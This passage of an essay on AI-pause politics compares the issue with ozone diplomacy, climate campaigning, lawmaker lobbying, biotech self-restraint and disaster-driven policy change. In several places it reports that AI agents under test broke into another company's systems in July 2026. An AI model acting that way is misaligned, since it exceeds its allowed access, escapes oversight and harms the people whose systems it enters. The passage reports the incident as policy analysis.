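American shoppers began giving up aerosol sprays before the government banned CFCs in them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made many household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs in them, and other large companies followed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, say this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. According to the legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. Official figures show a smaller fall in emissions of the gases. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins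 October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the Environmental Protection Agency, says that aerosols released 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41%.

Federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978, after many manufacturers had switched to other gases or to pumps. A few campaigners had helped, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which took the issue to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission refused to act in July 1975 for lack of evidence, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. But most people took part only by buying a different deodorant. Sunstein thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up a spray can is no hardship.

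Interest then faded, much as it did after the nuclear test ban. New reports in 1982 and 1983 predicted an ozone loss of only 2–4%, down from earlier estimates of 10–15%. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. By the mid-1980s, growing use in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the reduction from the American ban.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957, a faster loss than any forecast had predicted. Almost nobody lives there, and experts still disagreed about whether CFCs were to blame, but newspapers could now write about a "hole". In 1987 the United States Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action. At talks in Montreal that September, the Americans wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans wanted only a freeze. The two sides agreed to a 50% cut by 1998, and later agreements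 turned this into a complete phase-out.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs in September 1986, a year before the treaty. Its scientists had calculated that summer that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions.

DuPont also stood to make money from a worldwide limit on CFCs. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. It had stopped researching them in the early 1980s because customers would not buy them while cheaper CFCs were legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for them. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the gas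 was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

Dialogue Earth argues that progress on substitutes made policy easier to adopt long before the treaty. That fits spray cans, which pumps could already replace. For refrigeration, however, DuPont had promising chemicals in the laboratory but no reason to sell them until governments acted.

Even then, DuPont gave way slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's chairman said in March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after scientists reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over parts of the United States and Europe, the company called for a total phase-out. Three senators had recently written to remind it of its old promise, but it denied their letter had made any difference.

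Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances between campaigners and companies as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The coalition on ozone needed scientists, lobbyists, shoppers and a chemical company, but it did not need a mass movement.

### When a country gains by acting alone

Olson's collective action problem applies to countries as well as people, because each wants the others to pay for a cleaner atmosphere. Sunstein argues that ozone was an exception for the United States. He compares the EPA's estimates for the Montreal Protocol with those of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States signed but never ratified.

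| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Montreal's limits, acting alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto, with other countries | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| Kyoto's limits, acting alone | $0 | $325 billion |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap between them is too large for this difference to affect the comparison. Most of Montreal's projected benefit came from preventing over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. The United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if every other country had done nothing.

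The United States had good reason to control ozone-depleting chemicals on its own, but an even better reason to bring in other countries, because acting alone would only have delayed the losses. Without controls, the EPA expected the world to lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 and 50% by 2100. With American controls alone, the losses would have been 10.4% and 49%. Under the treaty, they would have been 1.9% and 1.2%.

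The Kyoto Protocol would have benefited Americans very little. It set no limits for China or India and required small emissions cuts from rich countries, so Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein stresses that politicians had these estimates at the time, and that other estimates put the cost of climate change much higher. But even if Kyoto's benefit to Americans had been ten times as large, at $120 billion, they would still have lost by joining. He thinks a better-designed climate treaty would be worth its cost to the world.

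National totals don't show who gains and who loses, and *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that they often fail to predict what a government will do. DuPont's history supports this, because a treaty that suited the largest CFC producer faced much less opposition. Magraw (2008) adds that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Ending the use of CFCs meant changing a few products, whereas ending fossil fuel use means changing how people heat their homes, travel, farm and make steel.

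### How the treaty made staying out expensive

A country could have refused to sign the Montreal Protocol and taken over the CFC business that others gave up. To prevent this, the treaty banned its members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside it.

Suppose a country earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs, and that joining the treaty would cost it $60 million a year. If treaty members buy 20% of its exports, staying out costs it $20 million in lost sales, so it stays out. Once members buy 80%, staying out costs $80 million, so it joins. It then stops buying these refrigerators from countries still outside, which gives them more reason to join, so each new member can bring in the next, as with Granovetter's marchers.

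Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its ban on trade with non-members, according to the economist Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Countries believed the threat because enforcing it would have benefited members by stopping production from moving abroad. The treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their costs, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty.

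Kyoto had no equivalent. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. But it could demand a looser limit for that period as a condition of taking part, so the penalty was in effect voluntary. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave. Barrett doubted that trade bans would solve this, because almost every product takes energy to make and a ban that seemed unfair could start a trade war. The European Union is now trying a narrower trade measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement.

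### What millions of climate protesters achieved

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, began to protest outside the Swedish parliament instead of going to school. Thirteen months later, organisers claimed that 7.6 million people had joined climate strikes around the world in one week. Organisers tend to overestimate turnout, but even a tenth of that number would be about 1,500 times the largest turnout claimed for an AI march.

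Extinction Rebellion blocked Waterloo Bridge and other parts of central London for 11 days in April 2019, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, in a motion that committed the government to nothing. The April blockades are a likelier cause than the group's "Summer of Uprising", which Waging Nonviolence credits, because the vote came before the summer. In June Britain passed a law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050, 25 years later than the group wanted. Ministers had asked their advisers about such a target the previous October, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's launch.

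The German government announced a carbon price of €10 a tonne on the day of the largest strike. Protesters called it far too low. By December, the government had raised it to €25 in negotiations with the states, several of which had Greens in government. Fabel and colleagues later found that the Greens gained more votes in parts of Germany where more young people had gone on strike. The strikes may therefore have affected the carbon price indirectly, by strengthening a party that could bargain over it.

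Environmental protests seem to have real but small effects on public opinion. Brehm and Gruhl compared Germans who happened to be interviewed just before and just after climate protests, and found that concern was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards. In Britain, researchers randomly chose 100 news articles about disruptive environmental protests between 2023 and 2025, showed each article to about 26 people, and compared these readers with 649 people who read nothing. Vandeweerdt reports the preliminary results in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*.

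| Measure | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13% |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% |

The changes are presumably in percentage points, since a sample of this size could hardly have detected anything smaller. The largest effect was on salience, which AI lacks, but people who have just read about the environment are bound to have it in mind. Reading an article did not measurably change how worried people were about the climate or what they intended to do. The researchers think the gain in policy support probably outweighs the loss of people who call themselves environmentalists, though five of the 12 colleagues they asked thought it too uncertain to say. British attitudes to the environment worsened over the same period, so any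 help from the protests was not enough to prevent the decline.

### How climate became a partisan issue

American politicians of both parties once took much the same position on climate change. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries. That year just under half of the voters in each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

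Kyoto gave fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks a reason to attack the science, and they did so for years. But Republican voters may also have been reacting to the messengers. Merkley and Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that it carried more messages about climate from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that scepticism among Republicans rose afterwards. The best-known campaigner, Al Gore, had been the Democratic candidate for president.

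The proposed remedy can affect whether people believe in the danger. In an experiment by Campbell and Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when they read it alongside a free-market solution, but only 22% did when they read it alongside government regulation. A treaty to stop AI training is regulation on a very large scale, so people who dislike regulation may find it easier to dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy.

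The partisan split has made American climate policy unreliable. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. If only one party supported an AI treaty, the United States could join and leave it in the same way, and other countries would know this when deciding whether to sign. AI isn't yet as partisan as climate change. People on the left and right signed the superintelligence statement, and voters of both parties have rejected data centres. But several Democrats have won elections after campaigning against data centres, which gives their party a reason to claim the issue and Republicans a reason to resist it.

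### What people believe about each other

In 2021 and 2022, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. Asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% said yes. Asked how many of their fellow citizens would say yes, people guessed 43% on average, and the average guess was too low in every country. People who thought more of their fellow citizens would give were also more willing to give themselves.

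Kuran's theory predicts this pattern, which may discourage people from acting. In a separate experiment with Americans, some of the same researchers corrected people's guesses, and donations to a climate charity rose.

However, it is easy to say yes to an interviewer, and most of the people who told Battiston and colleagues they would sign a petition never did. If promises about the climate are anywhere near as unreliable, the 43% guess is below the share of people who say they would act but far above the share who would do it. Campaigners who publish the 69% figure would correct the public's underestimate of what others say, but might also lead people to expect more action than will follow.

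A similar survey on AI could show whether people who fear extinction wrongly think they are alone. The climate evidence suggests that this mistaken belief would be worth correcting, but that it alone would not explain AI marches of 300 people. Millions joined the climate strikes while apparently underestimating how many others shared their concern.

### Where AI fits

| | Ozone in 1987 | Climate in 1997 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
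|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| Substitutes | About five years away, at a higher price | Mostly expensive | Narrower AI for some uses |
| Visibility of harm | A "hole" and a familiar disease | Gradual warming | Lost jobs and a break-in by AI agents, but no takeover |
| Who would pay for limits | Chemical companies, some of which gained | Almost everyone | AI companies, their investors and people who would benefit from later models |
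| Whether acting alone pays | Yes, for the United States | No, on the estimates of the time | Disputed |

AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but people disagree about whether the need for advanced chips will keep that number small. Unlike CFCs, a finished AI model can be copied and sent abroad in minutes.

Informed people also disagree about whether general AI has a substitute. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for a defined purpose. If such systems could provide most of the medical and scientific benefits, a company that sold them might support a pause for the same reasons that DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol. Someone who expects general AI to cure diseases that narrow AI can't would say that no substitute exists. Either way, the leading AI companies have more to lose from a pause than DuPont had from the protocol. CFCs brought DuPont $600 million a year, about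 2% of its revenue, and little profit, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Campaigners can take some encouragement from the 1978 ban on CFCs in most aerosol sprays. The United States imposed it before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, so people do not always need to see damage before they act. But the ban was cheap, and people already knew about skin cancer, which ozone loss was expected to increase. Scientists could also settle much of the argument about ozone by measuring it, while no instrument yet shows what goals a future AI would have.

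The sharpest disagreement is over whether one country would gain by stopping alone. Sunstein's method shows that the answer depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a pause would remove. Suppose a ten-year pause cost the United States $10 trillion. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the pause would pay for itself, counting only Americans now alive, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. That is about 3% of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and even a delay might remove that much. But it is more than three-quarters of the risk for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%, and one country could hardly remove that much while others carried on. Many people at AI companies also think that stopping alone would *raise*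 the risk by handing the lead to someone less careful, in which case it would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

An AI treaty could discourage countries from staying out by withholding something they need, most obviously advanced chips. But the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with. It might do better to offer countries that join chips for running existing models, subject to inspection. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members had agreed to help them pay for replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

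## Whether a mass movement is needed at all

The Montreal Protocol needed chemists, lobbyists and a cooperative manufacturer, but not a mass movement. Some people who fear extinction from AI hope to win a treaty the same way. A few thousand ministers, officials, researchers and executives will decide what happens to frontier AI, and persuading them directly may be quicker than recruiting a public that might persuade them later. PauseAI answers that many of these people already accept the argument but won't act until enough voters want them to.

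### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

When ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, it had about three people to do the work and no contacts among the politicians. The staff explained extinction risk to each politician who would meet them, then asked for a signature on a statement that calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament.

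Just under half of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in perhaps five to ten signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may have made some meetings easier to get, but on these figures a meeting was far more likely than an email to produce a signature.

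lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose. They compare its record with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it recruited lawmakers exceptionally fast for its size. But one of those campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, got 412 MPs to sign a motion in three and a half years, which is about ten a month to ControlAI's eight. Signing a motion is an easier thing to ask of an MP, and Friends of the Earth had a far larger staff. It also had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and it got its law, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

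ControlAI has since asked for more, in a bill that it drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue a treaty while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government refused to back the bill, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills from backbenchers rarely pass without government support, and this one will probably go little further than its second reading, due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

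Burnham did take up the other half of the request. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year. He wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the safeguards he proposed: human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent assessment of companies, and benefits for the public. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but none of these measures is a ban.

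ControlAI can claim some credit, but Burnham gave other reasons. He cited the AI Security Institute, the government's own body of experts, and a cyberattack on the welfare department that he said AI tools had made possible. He had also talked to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The institute and the two executives are all insiders of a kind, so the episode supports the case for working without a mass movement even if ControlAI's part in it was small.

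Lawmakers who sign the same statement can want different things, just as marchers can. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of the threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). Many marchers would object to the investment.

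Private persuasion also favours those with access to decision-makers. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Employees and their employers

AI companies find it hard to replace their best researchers, which gives those researchers bargaining power. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) credits this power and a shared culture for a series of early successes. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By June Google had said it would not renew the contract.

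The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Google took a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government in 2021, dismissed about 50 employees over protests against it in 2024, and dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025. Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems, including Maven, in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) and found that success was often partial or reversible. They advise people who win a concession to keep up the pressure while the other side carries it out, which requires an organisation that lasts after the initial anger fades.

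Employees don't always use their power in favour of caution. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days.

In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That September, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and xAI joined him in calling for slower development. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

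ControlAI's head, Miotti, objects in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that developing superintelligence more slowly would still produce it. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Later in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal rules are in place. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly supported the bill, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

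So far these people have mostly changed what a politician can say without sounding eccentric. A senator who wants to slow AI down can now quote the executives who build it. The law has changed much less. In November, Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation, including audits and measures to manage the pace of development. But Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee that month.

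The employees' leverage may also be temporary. It depends on their being scarce, and a company whose AI did most of its research would have less to fear from a resignation.

### The White House accord

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". About a week later, he signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No march about AI has led him to do anything comparable.

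On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check that its models don't get into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for these controls, and "will aim" to have had an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

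By early December, the accord had produced a timetable but no results that outsiders could check. Each company will hire its own auditor, as it does for its accounts, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. None of the dated commitments limits how capable a model may be. Making the accord legally binding would matter more than any of the milestones, and the White House has considered doing so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

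### Scientists who restrained themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the hazards. As far as anyone knows, researchers did. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk and not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines, which bound everyone who took its grants.

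Berg's colleagues mostly worked in universities, relied on a few public funders and had nothing to sell yet. They gave up months of work, whereas a long pause could cost AI companies most of their value. Drawing on the political scientist Mai'a Cross, Belfield says experts tend to persuade governments when they have access to decision-makers, are more united than their opponents, and act early, while the details still look technical. The biologists met all three conditions. AI researchers have access, but they disagree about the danger and are making their case after investors have committed enormous sums.

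The public did play some part in the 1970s. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and stopped the riskier experiments for about six months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the experiments go ahead with extra safeguards.

Human cloning is a closer precedent in one respect, because governments stopped it before anyone had done it. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Britain made it a crime to create a cloned baby in 2001, in a law that Parliament passed in about two weeks. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned baby.

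PauseAI accepts that governments dealt with human cloning without an organised constituency. But hardly anyone wanted human cloning. Around nine in ten Americans told Gallup it was morally wrong, and no large industry depended on it. PauseAI argues that companies and governments want advanced AI so much more than they wanted cloning that politicians will need voters behind them to say no.

### Whether voters' opinions count

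A mass movement would hardly be worth building if governments ignored ordinary people. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seemed to find that the US government does ignore them. They took 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people and of people richer than 90% of the country, and with the positions of powerful interest groups.

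A proposed policy change was adopted about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. After allowing for the views of the affluent and interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

Critics point out that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could miss real influence by average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 questions on which the majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. If a coin toss had decided each question, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. Gilens replies that majorities are too crude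 a measure, and that where the two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points, only the affluent seemed to influence policy.

Another of the study's results may be more useful to campaigners. The average citizens in the study had only answered a survey, but interest groups with a mass membership, such as trade unions and the pensioners' association AARP, had an independent influence a little over half that of business groups. If the same is true of AI, the opinion of the 62% of voters who think it could endanger humankind will have little effect by itself, but those voters might have some influence if they joined an organisation.

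Money may also have less influence when people are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on managers' expertise. On a prominent issue, politicians compete for votes, and lobbyists lose much of that advantage. The 530 ministerial meetings are an example of this kind of quiet politics. In November's local votes on data centres, by contrast, the developers' side lost 40 of 41 contests.

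This is a good but incomplete argument for making AI more prominent. Pollsters seldom ask a national sample about obscure subjects, so most of Gilens and Page's questions already concerned fairly prominent issues, yet average citizens still seemed to have little influence.

### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners sometimes say that no government can withstand protest by 3.5% of its people. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan on a dataset of several hundred violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. In 2013 Chenoweth observed that no campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak had failed.

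Chenoweth has since published several cautions about the figure. It describes past campaigns and isn't a law. Few campaigns got that big, and most of the successful ones won with fewer people. Large numbers may partly be a sign that a campaign is already winning. Newer data also include exceptions, such as the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, which failed although about 6% of the population joined.

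More importantly, the figure concerns campaigns against rulers. A dictator falls when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop obeying, which is more likely when their own relatives are in the crowd. An elected government can resist a demand for a new policy without soldiers, by waiting for the crowd to go home and risking defeat at the next election.

Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5% would be 2.4 million, nearly 5,000 times the largest turnout claimed for the London march of February 2026. The older marches in the table show that the threshold is a poor guide to policy.

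| March | People | Share of the population | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, AI, February 2026 | 500 at most | 0.0007% | No pause |
| New York, nuclear freeze, 1982 | 750,000 to 1 million | 0.3% to 0.4% | No freeze, but a missile treaty in 1987 |
| London, Iraq war, 2003 | About 1 million | 1.7% | Britain invaded a month later |
| The Hague, nuclear missiles, 1983 | About 550,000 | 3.8% | The government approved the missiles in 1985 |

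The Dutch protesters passed the threshold, but their government still agreed to take the missiles, which never arrived only because the 1987 treaty abolished them. The New York marchers were far below the threshold and may have had more influence. Even 2.4 million people in London could not vote out an American president or close a laboratory in San Francisco. Campaigners would do better to ask how many letters would worry the MPs or senators whose votes they need, since that number is probably much smaller than the threshold.

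### Who would end up in control of a movement

The fear that companies or experienced politicians would take over a mass movement is also an argument for doing without one. A captured movement might win rules that stopped only small companies, which would make the largest ones harder to regulate. Or it might win rules that stopped only American companies, which could leave China with the lead. One version of this objection is that private diplomacy would be better, because outsiders can't easily take over a negotiation they don't know about.

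PauseAI replies that the public is turning against AI whether or not anyone organises it. If a group worried about extinction doesn't direct that opposition, a group worried about copyright or jobs will, so staying out of mass politics would not keep opportunists out. PauseAI also argues that a president can cancel whatever the previous one granted in private, but that a policy is harder to cancel when voters care about it.

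Critics of mass campaigning worry that it could produce an industry that supervises itself with the government's approval. That objection applies at least as well to private diplomacy. The White House accord is already rather close to such an arrangement, and it came about without a mass movement. A large movement might have made the arrangement harder to pass off as a solution, provided its members knew what they had asked for.

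### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The dispute is about whether governments will impose a limit that AI companies oppose. More signatures from lawmakers would not settle it, since signing a statement commits them to little, but two events in the next year might. An auditor may object under the accord to a model that a company badly wants to release, and governments at the Manchester summit may agree to binding limits or only to principles. If companies have to accept real limits while the marches still draw only hundreds of people, the insiders will have been right that they did not need a mass movement. If the accord fails the first time enforcing it would bring serious losses, PauseAI's explanation will look stronger, though governments might instead not believe the danger is great enough.

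Researchers could sooner answer the narrower question of whether briefings and contact from constituents sway legislators. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose Michigan legislators to receive phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Those who were called were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it, though it was an easy bill to support. ControlAI and PauseAI could run a similar test on AI by randomly dividing 400 MPs into four groups of 100. One group would get a briefing, one letters from constituents, one both, and one neither.

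If 10% of MPs in one group and 25% in another backed an amendment on superintelligence, the difference would probably not be due to chance, although the trial could easily miss a gap of five points. If briefed MPs backed the amendment as often without letters as with them, PauseAI would have to show that its supporters matter at a later stage, such as a vote in which the government tells its own MPs to vote no.

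## Whether accidents bring people out

Many people who fear superintelligence expect the public to unite after a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. PauseAI wants volunteers ready for one, and some sceptics say they would worry more once AI had done real damage. In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into another company's systems, so these expectations can now be compared with what people did.

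### How an accident changes politics

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a sudden event that draws officials' attention to a problem. He thought that problems, policy ideas and political moods mostly develop separately, and that a new law becomes possible when all three briefly come together. A disaster can bring them together, but Kingdon said the disaster needed an "accompaniment", such as an existing worry or a policy someone had already worked out.

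Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, uses a narrower definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) breaks into four parts. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or show that worse harm is possible, the harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at about the same time. According to a summary of Birkland's work on MIT OpenCourseWare, such events help people who want change because attention makes the public more critical of existing policy, and those in charge have little time to present what happened in a favorable way.

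This research suggests that an accident has the most effect when the harm is visible, there is someone to blame, and an organised group is ready to respond with a policy it has already drafted. The Patriot Act shows why the draft matters. Congress passed it within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before the official commission reported on their causes. Birkland points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) that conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Campaigners who hope an AI accident will serve as a warning should therefore expect others to have drafts ready too, including people who want the security services to control AI.

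The theory was built to explain attention in Congress and the press. DeLeo and colleagues, for example, count entries in the Congressional Record and stories in the New York Times. An accident could have a large effect by these measures without anyone marching, so past accidents have to be checked for both attention and protest.

### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its fuel melted. Nobody died, but about 140,000 people left the area. On 6 May at least 65,000 people marched in Washington against nuclear power. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% of Americans in 1977 to 46% after the accident.

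This is the most encouraging case for people who hope a near miss will be enough, but the marchers already had a movement to join. Campaigners had opposed individual reactors for years, and in 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied a construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The accident gave these groups a much larger audience for their existing demand.

After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and tightened the rules on training and emergency planning. Birkland cites research showing that the American nuclear industry's political support had already collapsed by 1974, although many people believe the accident destroyed the industry. Because the accident did no visible damage, the industry could tell Congress that its back-up systems had worked. Oil companies had no such defence in 1989, when oil from the tanker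 Exxon Valdez covered Alaskan beaches and seabirds. Birkland credits public outrage over that spill with ending 14 years of deadlock in Congress over a law on clean-ups.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 did far more harm, and its fallout reached most of Europe. The Italian government briefly banned the sale of leafy vegetables. Two weeks after the explosion, more than 100,000 people marched in Rome. Campaigners then collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 1987 Italians voted by large majorities against nuclear power. Italy closed its last working reactors in 1990.

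French people had heard about the same explosion, but France kept building reactors and by 1990 got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. Italy got very little of its electricity from nuclear power, so giving it up was easier, and Italian campaigners could call a national vote, which French campaigners could not. Even an accident that frightens a whole continent seems to change policy mainly where people can force a decision and the country can manage without what it gives up.

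### A pandemic and a single death

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and at first it brought people together. Within days of a government appeal, about 750,000 people in Britain volunteered to help the health service. In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96–0 for a relief package worth about $2 trillion. A year later, another package of nearly the same size passed with no Republican votes.

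DeLeo and colleagues counted 11 federal laws passed on the pandemic by autumn 2020. These paid for tests, treatment, sick leave and business loans, but none was meant to prevent the next one. Reform after that was slow and sometimes went backwards. By autumn 2021, more than half of American states had limited the powers of their public health officials. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States.

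Covid-19 doesn't fit Birkland's definition well, because it spread over weeks, affected everyone, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. DeLeo and colleagues also wrote during the pandemic, when Congress had little time for anything but relief. Still, the pandemic is a reason to doubt that enough deaths would settle the argument over AI. The harm was visible and enormous, but people disagreed about whom to blame. The measures against the virus also disrupted everyone's life, though a pause in AI training would disrupt far fewer people.

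The death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in November 2017 did more for regulation in Britain. The public learned about the case in January 2019, when her father spoke to the BBC. The government had begun work on internet safety before she died. By the time her father spoke, two policy experts had proposed that online platforms should owe their users a legal duty of care, and children's charities were campaigning for new rules. The government proposed such a duty in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023.

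The case met all the theory's conditions, including a company to blame, but the law still came almost six years after the death. Passing it did not require a mass march. The largest public action over the act may have been a petition to repeal it, which gained more than 500,000 signatures in 2025, but Parliament kept the law.

### The break-ins of 2026

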